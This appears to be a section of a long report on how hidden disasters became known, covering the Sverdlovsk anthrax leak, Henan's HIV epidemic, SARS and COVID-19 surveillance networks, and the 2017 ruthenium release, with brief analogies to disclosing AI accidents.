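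A Russian official objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have infected far more people close to it. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud thins as it travels but also widens, so it passes over more people. They calculated that between 300 metres and three kilometres downwind, the dose at the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40, while the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only four. Medvedev's medical objection also failed. In earlier experiments, spores had survived for weeks in monkeys' lungs, and some of the animals had fallen ill as late as 90 days after exposure. The longest incubation among those who died in Sverdlovsk was 43 days.

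Meselson called the result "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The study established where the spores came from and how they spread, but could not establish what the laboratory had been doing or why they escaped. Estimates of the weight of the escaped spores ranged from a few milligrams to nearly a gram.

Boris Yeltsin, who was Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief at the time of the 1979 accident, partly acknowledged it as president of Russia. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and within months the head of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament publicly doubted this explanation.

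Ken Alibek, formerly Kanatjan Alibekov, was first deputy chief of Biopreparat, the civilian arm of the Soviet germ weapons programme, before he defected to the United States. He told PBS Frontline that the leak happened because workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system. The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* adds that, in his account, a technician had removed the clogged filter and left a note. Compound 19 belonged to the military, so Alibek was probably repeating what others had told him. He also dated the leak to 30 March, three days before the infected reservists started their classes. His explanation is plausible, but the map of victims does not confirm it.

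### Henan: a doctor with blood samples

In the early 1990s, health authorities in Henan began buying blood plasma from poor farmers to make money. Collection stations pooled the blood of several sellers, separated the plasma in a centrifuge and returned the remaining blood to the sellers so that they could sell again sooner. One infected seller could therefore infect the rest.

Wang Shuping was a hepatitis researcher at a station in the district of Zhoukou. In *How I Discovered the HIV Epidemic and What Happened to Me Afterwards* (2012), she recounts testing 64 samples there and finding hepatitis C antibodies in 34% of them. She reported this to the Ministry of Health in 1992. The ministry made hepatitis C screening compulsory the following year, and she lost her job at the station. She knew that HIV spreads by the same routes as hepatitis C, so in 1994 she set up a testing centre with her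 own savings.

In March 1995 she identified a man with HIV who had just sold blood in three counties. Provincial officials told her that testing every station would cost too much. She bought test kits from three manufacturers, collected 409 samples and tested each with all three kits. Thirteen percent were positive. When a local health official questioned her results, she took 55 of the positive samples to the Institute of Virology in Beijing, but could not afford its fee. On her way out she met the president of its parent academy, Zeng Yi, who ordered his staff to test 16 of them immediately. Thirteen were positive and three were suspicious.

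The government acted on her findings but kept them secret. In spring 1996 it closed the country's collection stations and required them to test for HIV when they reopened. Some illegal stations kept operating. Estimates of the number of people infected vary widely; one Chinese AIDS researcher put the number at about 300,000.

The public learned of the epidemic gradually. Gao Yaojie, a retired professor of gynaecology, visited the affected villages, often at her own expense. Some Chinese journalists wrote about the villages and lost their jobs. An anonymous article, "The Blood Wound", appeared in 1999, and both Wang and Gao endorsed it. Wang also took a top-secret report from the health ministry's files to David Cowhig, a science officer at the American embassy. In August 2001 a deputy health minister, Yin Dakui, admitted publicly that China had a serious AIDS epidemic. But in 2002 police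 detained the activist Wan Yanhai for about a month after he circulated an internal Henan document on AIDS.

A retired health official smashed the sign of Wang's testing centre with a baton and hit her when she tried to keep him from the equipment. Her superiors later closed the centre and left her without pay for a year. She moved to the United States in 2001, and said she had lost "my job, my marriage and my happiness" by speaking out, according to The China Project's *R.I.P. Wang Shuping, China's HIV whistleblower*. Gao and Wan also went into exile. In *She was a persecuted hero of China's rural HIV crisis*, Gao writes that only four of China's four million medical workers took up the fight before the government admitted the epidemic. Officials also reprimanded Jiang Yanyong and Li Wenliang, the doctors who later spoke out about SARS and COVID-19.

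### What made the testimony believable

| | Kyshtym | Sverdlovsk | Henan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | September 1957 | 2 April 1979 | HIV spreading by 1995 |
| Public disclosure | November 1976 | January 1980 | 1999 |
| Confirmation | December 1979 | November 1994 | 1995, in secret |
| Acknowledgment | June 1989 | May 1992, partial | August 2001 |
| Acknowledgment gap | 12 years 7 months | 12 years 4 months | about 2 years |

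Physical evidence mattered most when outsiders could check it without trusting the person who brought it. Zeng Yi's laboratory could test Wang's samples overnight, so he did not have to rely on her word. The Oak Ridge scientists could read the same journals Medvedev had read. In Sverdlovsk, foreigners could not examine the decisive evidence for 13 years, and in that time sensible people believed the wrong account.

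Agreement between sources was less reliable than it looked. Medvedev showed that the anthrax stories in Bild, a German tabloid, and in Nature both came from Posev, though neither acknowledged it. Bild left out some technical details, but Nature even repeated the name of a supposed bacterial strain, V-21. All three publications therefore relied on a single anonymous source. The CIA had a similar problem with Kyshtym. Its first report, reproduced in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, drew on Soviet visitors to the 1958 Brussels Fair who "independently but consistently" described an atomic explosion that spring. They were months out on the date and wrong about the type of explosion, so they had probably all heard the same rumour. Tumerman's account was stronger because he had seen the land himself and Medvedev's journals were a completely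 separate source.

Witnesses' access to the event limited what they could get right. Medvedev knew the ecologists but not the plant, and his mistake about the town led CIA image analysts to look for a nuclear waste site near Blagoveshchensk, west of the Urals, in December 1976. They found none and closed the project. But good access did not guarantee accuracy. The Soviet physicians of 1988 had dealt with the outbreak themselves, and they were wrong about how most of the victims caught the disease.

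Wang had the best access of anyone, which made her the easiest to identify and punish. Medvedev and Tumerman spoke long after the accident and from abroad, where the Soviet authorities could do little to them. An employee who discloses an accident inside an AI company would be in a position much like Wang's.

### Why governments that knew kept quiet

The CIA's Brussels report is dated 23 May 1958, eight months after the explosion at Kyshtym. Later informants told the agency that food shops had been closed for fear of radiation and that villages had been burned after their inhabitants left with only the clothes they wore. These reports became public in November 1977, when the American citizens' group Critical Mass obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency released 14 documents and withheld 15, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*.

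Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, argues that the CIA had a clear picture by 1960, and that Washington kept quiet to protect its young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford. The CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an internal memorandum, offers some support for this. An advisory panel had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct Medvedev's "exaggerated" one. The memorandum advised against it, because Americans were arguing about nuclear safety and waste and the agency might be drawn into the dispute.

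The same memo suggests that the CIA's picture was unclear, however. Its author called an explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event", although one had happened 21 years earlier. The CIA knew that there had been a serious accident but misunderstood its cause. It also had informants to protect, and cited its duty to guard intelligence sources when it withheld documents. Protecting sources is the motive that Carnegie and Carson describe. For AI, the most relevant motive may be fear of questions at home, since a government that exposed a rival's accident could face awkward questions about its own similar systems.

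The United States behaved differently over Sverdlovsk. It had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it had no equivalent of Hanford to protect, and the outbreak suggested that its rival was breaking a treaty. But the accusation was so useful to Washington that others could more easily doubt it. Even American agencies disagreed about how much the outbreak proved. In the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret document from March 1980, most concluded that the facility very probably still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident had involved weapons material, but found too little evidence of current production. Public and diplomatic pressure did not settle the matter quickly either. Hoffman (2010) published Soviet documents that show leaders still debating how to cover up the programme in the last years of the Cold War, while the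 United States and Britain protested.

Uncovering the spread of HIV in Henan depended heavily on one diplomat, Cowhig, who writes in *Reporting on the Spread of HIV in China* (2019) that he was always afraid for his sources and usually took no notes. He could publish translations of Chinese articles without exposing anyone, and the embassy put them on its website with unclassified versions of his reports. Chinese doctors had helped by leaving hints in medical journals. One author told him that an article's alarming conclusion rested on confidential data that could not be included.

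In 2000, at a meeting with a visiting United Nations official, he told a table of foreign diplomats that he had seen secret documents proving that Beijing had known about the epidemic since 1995. Wang told him afterwards that health ministry staff had spent 36 hours checking whether any files were missing. Two days later, she said, three ministries met and tripled central spending on HIV prevention. The only evidence for that meeting is Wang's account, which Cowhig passed on, but she was well placed to hear about it.

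## SARS and COVID-19: rumours, leaked notices and disease-reporting networks

ProMED, an email list for news of unusual outbreaks, started in 1994 with 40 subscribers. It was an early form of event-based surveillance, which supplements official case counts by searching news, rumours and informal reports for signs of disease. Such networks detected both SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 in 2019 from outside China. Both times, Chinese officials confirmed the outbreak within about a day but withheld more important information for weeks.

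### How the networks collect reports

ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, relies on people to send in reports and assess them. *Unfettered flow* (Burki, 2023) explains that anyone can send a report, confidentially if they wish. The moderators, who receive a stipend, are specialists in fields such as virology or veterinary medicine. They read the reports, search the news and social media themselves, and publish what seems important with their own comments. If they can't confirm a report, they may still publish it as a "request for information", which asks subscribers whether they know more. ProMED had nearly 80,000 subscribers in 2021, including doctors, vets, officials and journalists, so there was a fair chance one of them worked near any outbreak.

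The Canadian government's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) combines software with analysts. The idea for it came in 1994, when television broadcasts reported plague in Surat, India. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021) describes its daily routine. The software collects about 7,000 articles a day, most of them from a commercial news database. It removes duplicates, translates and sorts the rest, scores them for relevance and filters out about half. A team of analysts working in nine languages reads the remaining 3,500 and puts 1,000 to 1,500 into a database for health officials around the world. The analysts can also email urgent articles to subscribers as alerts.

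HealthMap, founded at Boston Children's Hospital in 2006, is almost entirely automatic. It gathers reports from ProMED, from news aggregators such as Google and Baidu, and from official sources, classifies them by disease and place, and plots them on a map. Automation is cheaper and faster than using analysts, but it produces more false positives.

The networks share much of their material. HealthMap includes ProMED's posts, for example, and an article that one network finds is likely to reach the others. Agreement between the networks may therefore be weak evidence, as it was among the newspapers that repeated Posev's story about Sverdlovsk.

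### SARS in Guangdong, 2002–03

SARS is a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus that was unknown when the outbreak began. The first known patient fell ill in Foshan, in Guangdong province in southern China, on 16 November 2002, according to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*. Eleven days later, GPHIN picked up reports of illness in China. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* describes an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong. But *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (Heymann and Rodier, 2004), written by two WHO officials soon after the epidemic, says the reports were about influenza in mainland China. An American surveillance network had noticed similar reports from Beijing and Guangzhou, with influenza B as the suspected cause.

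The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 5 and 11 December. On 12 December they replied in detail that laboratories had examined 23 influenza viruses, all but one of them type B, and that the number of cases was normal for the season. The WHO found this reassuring. The reply may well have been accurate, since later investigations suggest that influenza and SARS were both spreading in Guangdong that November. The SARS patients were in small clusters in several towns, with no obvious connection between them.

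GPHIN's signal led to little mainly because it pointed to the wrong disease, so the WHO's question and China's answer were both about influenza. GPHIN also relied mostly on English-language sources at the time, and its software could not process Chinese until 2004. China had no duty to volunteer information, because the treaty rules then in force required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

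In early February 2003 the disease began spreading much faster among hospital staff, and on 8 February Guangdong's government informed Beijing. Two days later ProMED published an email forwarded by an infectious disease specialist in Maryland. The email's author had heard from an acquaintance in Guangzhou, met through a teachers' chat room, that hospitals there had closed and people were dying. ProMED's moderator added that the cause and extent of the outbreak were unclear, and asked for more information. The same day, the WHO's Beijing office received an email about a disease in Guangdong that had supposedly killed more than 100 people.

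Within 24 hours of ProMED's post, officials in Guangdong publicly acknowledged 305 cases. The health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths to the WHO on 11 February. The rumour had exaggerated the deaths at least twentyfold if the official count was right, but there was a serious epidemic.

Burki writes that the story of this post has become something like folklore in global health. Officials acknowledged the outbreak one day after the post and 87 days after the first patient fell ill. The timing is consistent with the post having forced the admission, but officials may have been preparing a statement anyway, because Guangdong had already told Beijing and the rumours reached both the WHO and a mailing list in the United States on the same day.

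The acknowledgment was also incomplete. On 12 February the ministry incorrectly told the WHO that the outbreak was coming under control. The infections at the Hong Kong hotel followed later that month. The WHO issued global alerts on 12 and 15 March, while China was obstructing the entry of WHO investigators.

### Jiang Yanyong and the hidden cases in Beijing

By spring the disease had reached Beijing. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said the city had had 12 cases and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at one of the city's main military hospitals, had heard from colleagues that another army hospital alone had 60 SARS patients, of whom at least six had died. On 4 April he sent a signed letter to two television stations. Neither broadcast it, but foreign journalists obtained it, and Time magazine published his figures on 8 April.

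Military hospitals did not report their patients to the civilian health authorities, which helps explain why the official count was so low. After Jiang's letter, a WHO team was able to visit some of these hospitals and estimated that Beijing had between 100 and 200 cases. On 20 April the government raised the city's confirmed cases from 37 to 339 and removed the health minister and the mayor. The acknowledgment gap this time was 12 days.

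Jiang's letter was much harder to dismiss than the chat-room rumour. He was a senior doctor and Communist Party member, and he named a hospital and gave a number that inspectors could check.

### What the WHO can do with a rumour

SARS led governments to rewrite the International Health Regulations, the treaty on diseases that cross borders, which binds 196 countries. They adopted the new version in 2005, and it took effect in June 2007. Article 6 replaced the short list of reportable diseases with a duty to notify the WHO of any event that may be an international emergency, within 24 hours of assessing it. Articles 9 and 10 cover cases where a government hides an outbreak instead of reporting it.

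Article 9 lets the WHO use unofficial reports such as ProMED's, but before acting on one it must consult the government concerned and try to get the report verified. The WHO may keep its source confidential only where this is "duly justified", so a doctor who writes to it in secret runs some risk of being identified. The article also requires other countries to inform the WHO, within 24 hours as far as practicable, if they find evidence, such as an infected traveller, of a danger beyond their borders.

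Article 10 sets the 24-hour deadline, which a government can meet by acknowledging the request and supplying whatever information it has. The WHO must then offer to help assess the danger. If the government refuses and the risk is large enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries. It cannot impose fines, and it needs the government's consent to send inspectors. The procedure can still work quickly. In November 2023, China answered a request about pneumonia in children within about a day.

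In June 2024, governments agreed amendments to the International Health Regulations, which took effect on 19 September 2025 except in the United States, which had rejected them. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", required each country to designate an authority to coordinate how it carries out the treaty, and set up a committee of member states to support implementation. The basic procedure for rumours did not change, so the WHO still has to ask the government first and depends on its answer.

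### Wuhan, 30 and 31 December 2019

On 30 December 2019 the health commission of Wuhan, a city of 11 million in central China, sent hospitals two "urgent notices" about patients with unexplained pneumonia, some of whom had a connection to a seafood market. Internet users leaked the notices within minutes, according to the US Congressional Research Service's chronology *COVID-19 and China* (2020).

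Between the two notices, Ai Fen, the head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, sent colleagues and a former classmate a photograph of a patient's laboratory report with a positive SARS result circled in red. A few hours later, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, shared the photograph with old classmates in a private chat group. It spread widely overnight and alerted Chinese journalists to what the notices might mean.

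The laboratory was nearly right, because the virus was a close relative of the SARS virus. Li's warning to his classmates was sound, but it gave the disease the wrong name, so the police could call it false. They reprimanded him on 3 January. He later caught the disease and died on 7 February.

On the morning of 31 December, a reporter for Yicai, a financial news service owned by a state media group, rang the health commission's hotline and confirmed that the notices were genuine. In the eastern United States, where it was still the evening of 30 December, ProMED's deputy editor, Marjorie Pollack, found an email from a colleague in Taiwan about an outbreak in Wuhan. She and others spent an hour and a half looking for a second, independent source. ProMED's resulting post, *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), combined the confirmed notices with a second Chinese news story, which quoted an official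 count of 27 cases, seven of them critical. Pollack commented that the social media activity reminded her of the first rumours about SARS, but she thought the difference was the "transparency of the local government".

| Event | Time in Wuhan |
|---|---|
| Urgent notices leak | 30 December |
| Yicai reports that they are genuine | 31 December, about 10:00 |
| GPHIN analyst notices the outbreak | 31 December, 11:30 |
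| ProMED post | 31 December, 12:59 |
| City's first public statement | 31 December |
| WHO's China office formally requests verification | 1 January |
| China begins regular reports to the WHO, by its own account | 3 January |
| Genome published | 11 January |
| China confirms spread between people | 20 January |

The other networks found the outbreak at almost the same time. The American artificial intelligence system Burki mentions, HealthMap, issued its own alert but rated the outbreak only three out of five for seriousness. The Canadian company BlueDot also detected it that day. The timing was so close because they all relied on news of the same leak. Without the leak, they might have found nothing until the authorities chose to speak.

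The leak and the calls from Chinese reporters that followed are the more likely causes of Wuhan's public statement. ProMED's post probably did not prompt it, since the post already quoted an official count. The post had more effect at WHO headquarters in Geneva. Michael Ryan, the head of the WHO's emergencies programme, said headquarters learned of the outbreak from ProMED and told its China office to request verification.

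The office made the formal request on 1 January. By China's own account, it began reporting regularly to the WHO on 3 January, which suggests that it missed the 24-hour deadline. Ryan later told journalists that governments had "24 to 48 hours", but the treaty allows only 24. In its first formal statement, on 5 January, the WHO said that its China office "was informed" of the cases on 31 December, but not by whom. The Congressional Research Service concludes that China may never have notified the WHO on its own initiative, which Article 6 required.

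### What China held back until later in January

Laboratories abroad needed the virus's genome to design tests. In late December, several Chinese companies told Wuhan hospitals that the hospitals' samples contained a new coronavirus. One of the companies, BGI Genomics, had sequenced the whole genome by 26 December, according to the Chinese news organisation Caixin. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had the genome on 2 January. China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) had it on 3 January, according to a paper by its experts, or 7 January, according to the government's chronology.

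A team led by Zhang Yongzhen, of Fudan University in Shanghai, finished its sequence on 5 January and submitted it to GenBank, an American database. On the morning of 11 January, the team posted the genome on an open website. Later that day, China CDC and two other groups released their sequences, and the WHO announced that it had received sequences from the Chinese authorities. Officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. According to Caixin, BGI had sequenced the genome 16 days before it was published, and China CDC's experts say their agency had sequenced it eight days before.

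Evidence that people were infecting one another took longer to emerge. On 14 January the WHO was still repeating a preliminary Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that this was happening. On 20 January China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people and that medical staff had been infected. At the end of the month, Chinese scientists reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that close contacts had been infecting one another since mid-December. They worked this out afterwards from case histories, so their finding does not establish when officials knew. But seven of the patients they studied were health workers who had fallen ill by 11 January, and it is hard to believe that nobody treating them suspected the cause.

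How soon information leaks probably depends largely on how many people hold it. The notices went to hospitals across the city, where any of hundreds of employees could photograph them. Only a few laboratories had the genome, and on 3 January the National Health Commission ordered them not to publish without permission. The evidence of spread was in separate case files, which doctors in one hospital could not easily combine. After an AI accident, the counterpart of the genome might be the developer's logs, which would help others protect themselves but which perhaps only a few dozen employees can read.

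Earlier disclosure would have helped only if others had acted on it. An independent panel set up by the WHO concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January, when the WHO's emergency committee first met. The committee put off its decision until 30 January, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. The panel also thought that the WHO could have told countries earlier that the virus was spreading between people, rather than warning only that it might.

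### Could the networks have noticed COVID-19 earlier?

*Monitoring online media reports for the early detection of unknown diseases* compared, in retrospect, how quickly ProMED, HealthMap and PADI-web, another system that monitors online news, detected COVID-19 in late 2019. ProMED was the fastest, one day ahead of the official notification. Time zones probably account for much of that lead, because ProMED's post is dated 30 December in American time, when it was already the afternoon of 31 December in Wuhan. The study also found that early news articles mentioned "pneumonia symptoms" and a "mystery illness", and that the names of the virus and its family appeared only after scientists had identified it. A system that searches for known diseases would therefore have found little at first.

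*Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* (2020) describes a search of Google, Baidu and EpiWatch, an Australian database of outbreak news, for Chinese reports of pneumonia or severe respiratory illness from 1 October 2019. The search found very few reports from before 31 December, and one of them, dated 26 December, had been retracted. Because official accounts put the first cases at around 8 December, the study suggests that censors had suppressed the news.

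The retraction is some evidence of this, but the lack of reports is weaker evidence. There were only 27 known cases at the end of the month, in a large city in winter, when pneumonia is common. Local doctors may not have noticed a pattern until late December, in which case journalists had nothing to report and censors had nothing to remove. A search made months later would also miss any articles that censors had deleted without trace, which would be some of the best evidence for its conclusion.

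The same study found a report of a man with severe pneumonia in Xiangyang, another city in Hubei province, on 22 November. Doctors transferred him to Wuhan about one incubation period before the first recognised cases there. The study recommends investigating his case further, but nothing in the report shows that he had COVID-19. He stands out only because of what happened in Wuhan afterwards. In November, an analyst would have seen the report as one of many about pneumonia from around the world. Hindsight similarly affects satellite evidence, including the images of crowded hospital car parks that a disputed study used to suggest that the epidemic began in autumn.

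GPHIN's analysts reviewed the preceding months and found no information that could have led to an earlier signal. They were checking their own work, but the Canadian panel also saw no evidence that GPHIN could have detected the outbreak sooner. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic, suggests that global alerts might have gone out about a week earlier if American laboratories had tested two samples from California more urgently. By then the virus had already spread through Mexico and the United States. None of the early findings in either country was exceptional on its own, because they came at the end of the flu season.

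### How long outbreaks take to come to light

In 2010 Chan and colleagues measured the speed of detection for 281 outbreaks that the WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) summarises their results and adds another 66 outbreaks. Both studies measure the time from the first patient's symptoms or visit to a doctor until someone discovered the outbreak, and until the first public report.

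In the original study, the median time was 23 days for an outbreak to be discovered and 32 days for it to become public. Discovery became about 7.3% faster each year, and public communication 6.2% faster. In the longer series the medians were 20 and 32 days, and the annual improvements had slowed to 5.5% and 2.5%. By this measure China disclosed COVID-19 faster than usual, since about 23 days passed between the first recognised cases and Wuhan's public statement. Helen Clark, who co-chaired the WHO's independent panel, said in UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021) that detection may have been quick by the standards of earlier new diseases, but that viruses move "in minutes and hours".

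The new regulations appear to have done little to speed up disclosure. After they took effect in June 2007, an undiscovered outbreak was 1.84 times as likely to be discovered on any given day as before. For public communication the ratio was only 1.18, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.49, so there may have been no improvement. The faster discovery may also have had another cause, because when Kluberg and colleagues compared the periods before and after other years, the difference was largest at 2005, two years before the regulations took effect. Governments alarmed by SARS may already have been improving their surveillance.

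Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy trend across four groups of cases ranked by how democratic the country was, and the margins of error are wide. But the most and least democratic groups differ as one would expect if autocracies find outbreaks and then keep quiet about them. In the most democratic quarter of cases, the median outbreak took 17 days to discover and 23 to become public, so the medians are six days apart. In the least democratic quarter, the medians were 10 and 32.5 days, more than 22 days apart. Countries in the second-least democratic quarter were the slowest to publish, at 47 days, but they were also the slowest to discover outbreaks.

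These studies probably make disclosure look faster than it is. They include only outbreaks that the WHO eventually listed in its public bulletins, so they miss any outbreak that a government successfully concealed. They also exclude laboratory accidents, so Sverdlovsk would not have counted even if it had happened during the years they covered.

### GPHIN's missing alerts

Between 1998 and 2001, GPHIN was the first to pick up 56% of the 578 outbreaks that the WHO later verified. It sent 887 alerts in 2009, mostly about pandemic influenza, and 198 in 2013. In most other years of that decade it sent between 21 and 90. In 2019 it sent one, in May, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021).

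Managers had evidently told analysts to stop issuing alerts, or made approval much harder to get, but the review panel found no written record of who decided this or why. Some senior officials worried that people would mistake an alert for Canada's official position on events in another country. Some of the managers directly responsible for GPHIN could not explain what the alerts were for. The network's staff had also shrunk from the equivalent of 16.4 full-time employees in 2010–11 to 10.9 in 2019–20, although its spending fell much less.

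The pause does not seem to have delayed GPHIN's detection of COVID-19, but it did limit who heard about it. The analyst on duty noticed the outbreak about an hour and a half before ProMED's post, and the news went into the next morning's Daily Report, which only Canadian officials receive. GPHIN issued no alert, so its foreign subscribers (537 in late 2020, including 54 at the WHO) would have had to look in its database. But the WHO's own news-monitoring system takes about a fifth of its material from GPHIN, so WHO staff may have seen the articles there. The panel made 36 recommendations in 2021, including that early warning signals should remain a core function.

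### ProMED's money and its successors

ProMED costs only about $1 million a year to run, but few donors want to pay for salaries and servers. Its owner, the International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID), began trying to raise that sum in October 2022 and received $20,000. In July 2023, ISID told users in a letter, *Important Updates to ProMED*, that the network was "in dire financial straits". ISID had switched off ProMED's Twitter and RSS feeds to stop others from copying its data and had limited searches to the previous month's posts, and it planned to charge for subscriptions.

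In August, 21 of the 38 paid editors and moderators went on strike and called for ProMED to move to a new host organisation (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2023). Three more soon joined them. In its *Statement on the future of ProMED*, ISID admitted that it had paid some moderators late and said that the service had always run on very little money.

Former moderators helped to build a rival, BEACON, a free network at Boston University that opened in 2025. The 2023 plan for the network listed many of them among its experts (BEACON, 2023). HealthMap supplies BEACON with signals from the web, which a language model translates and ranks before human experts assess them (Boston University, *BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool Powered by AI*). By November 2026, BEACON was tracking bird flu in European dairy cows and Californian elephant seals (Davis, 2026, *Reviewing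 a Harrowing Year for Outbreaks*).

ProMED survived as well. ISID's *Invest in the Mission*, a fundraising page online in November 2026, lists 14,962 users and more than 8,400 reports a year. ProMED had nearly 80,000 subscribers in 2021, though users and subscribers may not be counted the same way. Its moderators still publish contested reports alongside corrections. On 4 October 2026 they posted a report that a laboratory worker in the Russian region of Irkutsk had died of pneumonic plague. The next day's posts, listed on ProMED's *Protecting Global Health, One Alert at a Time*, included one in Russian that refuted a suspicion of plague in a fatal pneumonia case in Irkutsk.

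A week later, WHO (2026) announced a strategy under which, by 2030, every country should be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. In the outbreaks that Kluberg and colleagues studied, discovery alone took a median of 20 days.

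## Ruthenium in 2017 and the Nyonoksa explosion in 2019: radiation without a full admission

In autumn 2017, Europe's radiation laboratories detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a product of nuclear fission, within a few days. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia has always denied that there was an accident. In August 2019, Russia admitted that an explosion at the Nyonoksa naval test range, on the White Sea, had killed five nuclear specialists. It never said exactly what they were working on, and within days of the explosion several Russian stations that monitor the air for radioactivity stopped sending data abroad.

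### The ruthenium cloud

A laboratory in Milan was the first to report the ruthenium, on Monday 2 October 2017, the day when most European laboratories change their weekly air filters. It sent its report to the Ring of Five, an informal network founded by five countries in the mid-1980s that now connects laboratories in 22. The Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported ruthenium later the same day. On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 European member states for their measurements and for any known source. All of them sent data, but none declared an accident.

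*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiles more than 1,300 measurements of ruthenium in the air and on the ground. The measurements came from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. The highest concentration in Europe, at Zimnicea in Romania, was 0.176 becquerels per cubic metre. Based on dose figures from France's radiation protection institute, IRSN (2018), someone who breathed that air for three days would have received less than a thousandth of the yearly dose limit for the public.

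Masson and colleagues estimate the release at 250 terabecquerels, or 250 trillion decays a second, and IRSN estimates it at between 100 and 300. This is only a few grams of ruthenium-106, but most earlier accidents at reprocessing plants, which recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel, had released far less of it. The 1973 accident at Windscale in England released 0.37 terabecquerels, and the 1993 accident at Tomsk-7 in Siberia released 0.52. The 1957 explosion near Kyshtym released more, about 2,700.

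### Timing, wind and chemistry

Romania's stations gave the clearest picture of the cloud because they changed their filters every few hours. Those in the east detected ruthenium on 29 September. The cloud then moved west, and by 4 October it had gone. No Romanian station detected it on more than three days, which suggests that the release lasted less than a day. Many stations across about 600 kilometres detected it at the same time, and a cloud becomes that wide only after travelling a long way.

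Mayak, the nuclear complex in the southern Urals where the Kyshtym tank had exploded, denied being the source. Rosatom's *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* pointed to very high concentrations in Romania and Slovakia, about 3,000 kilometres from the plant. Much of the difference between Romania's readings and those elsewhere comes from the way laboratories calculate concentrations. If a cloud takes one day to pass two identical samplers, and one filter is in place for that day and the other for the whole week, both collect the same amount of ruthenium. But the laboratory with the weekly filter divides that amount by seven times as much air, so it reports a seventh of the concentration. When Masson and colleagues converted all the readings to seven-day averages, Romania no longer stood out.

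They then used back trajectories, as the Swedes had in 1986. Two of the paths they calculated for Zimnicea passed close to Mayak. If the ruthenium came from there, it was released between the evening of 25 September and noon the next day. IRSN instead simulated releases from a grid of 720 possible sources across Europe and western Russia, and compared the results with 368 measurements. For sources between the Volga and the Urals, more than 40% of the simulated concentrations were within a factor of two of the measured ones. The share was about 30% for sources at the border between Russia and Ukraine, and below 20% towards western Europe. Even the best sources matched fewer than half of the measurements this closely, so the simulations could narrow the origin down to a region but couldn't identify the plant.

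The air-monitoring filters from 2017 contained only ruthenium, which pointed to a plant that reprocesses used nuclear fuel. A reactor accident would have released many other fission products as well. In reprocessing, workers dissolve used fuel in nitric acid. If the solution gets hotter than about 100°C, some of the ruthenium can turn into a gas, ruthenium tetroxide. The plant's filters catch solid particles, including caesium and strontium, but the gas passes through and becomes solid again as it cools outside.

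The fuel was also unusually fresh. Some filters contained ruthenium-106, which halves in about a year, and a trace of ruthenium-103, which halves in 39 days. Masson and colleagues calculated from the ratio of the two that the fuel had left its reactor only 530 to 590 days earlier. The French plant at La Hague waits at least four years before reprocessing fuel. Mayak may have used fresher fuel because it had agreed to make an extremely concentrated source of cerium-144 for a neutrino experiment in Italy. Cerium-144 decays quickly, so older fuel would have contained too little of it. Mayak cancelled the order shortly after the release. This evidence is circumstantial, and Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, says the cerium work that autumn involved only material with barely detectable traces of ruthenium.

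The radioactive isotopes alone could not rule out a military source, because fuel used only briefly, as in making plutonium for weapons, produces ruthenium that looks younger than it is. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements of the stable isotopes, whose proportions depend on the fuel and the reactor but do not change with time. The ruthenium on four filters from before and after the cloud matched natural ruthenium. On a filter used in Vienna during the week of the cloud, between 65% and 90% of the ruthenium had come from a reactor, and its isotopes matched fully used fuel from a VVER, a Russian type of civilian power reactor. Many countries have VVERs but few have reprocessing plants, and Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from one VVER model. *Identification of a chemical fingerprint linking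 the undeclared 2017 release of 106Ru* (Cooke, Botti and colleagues, 2020) also connected the material to fuel reprocessing.

### Russia's explanations

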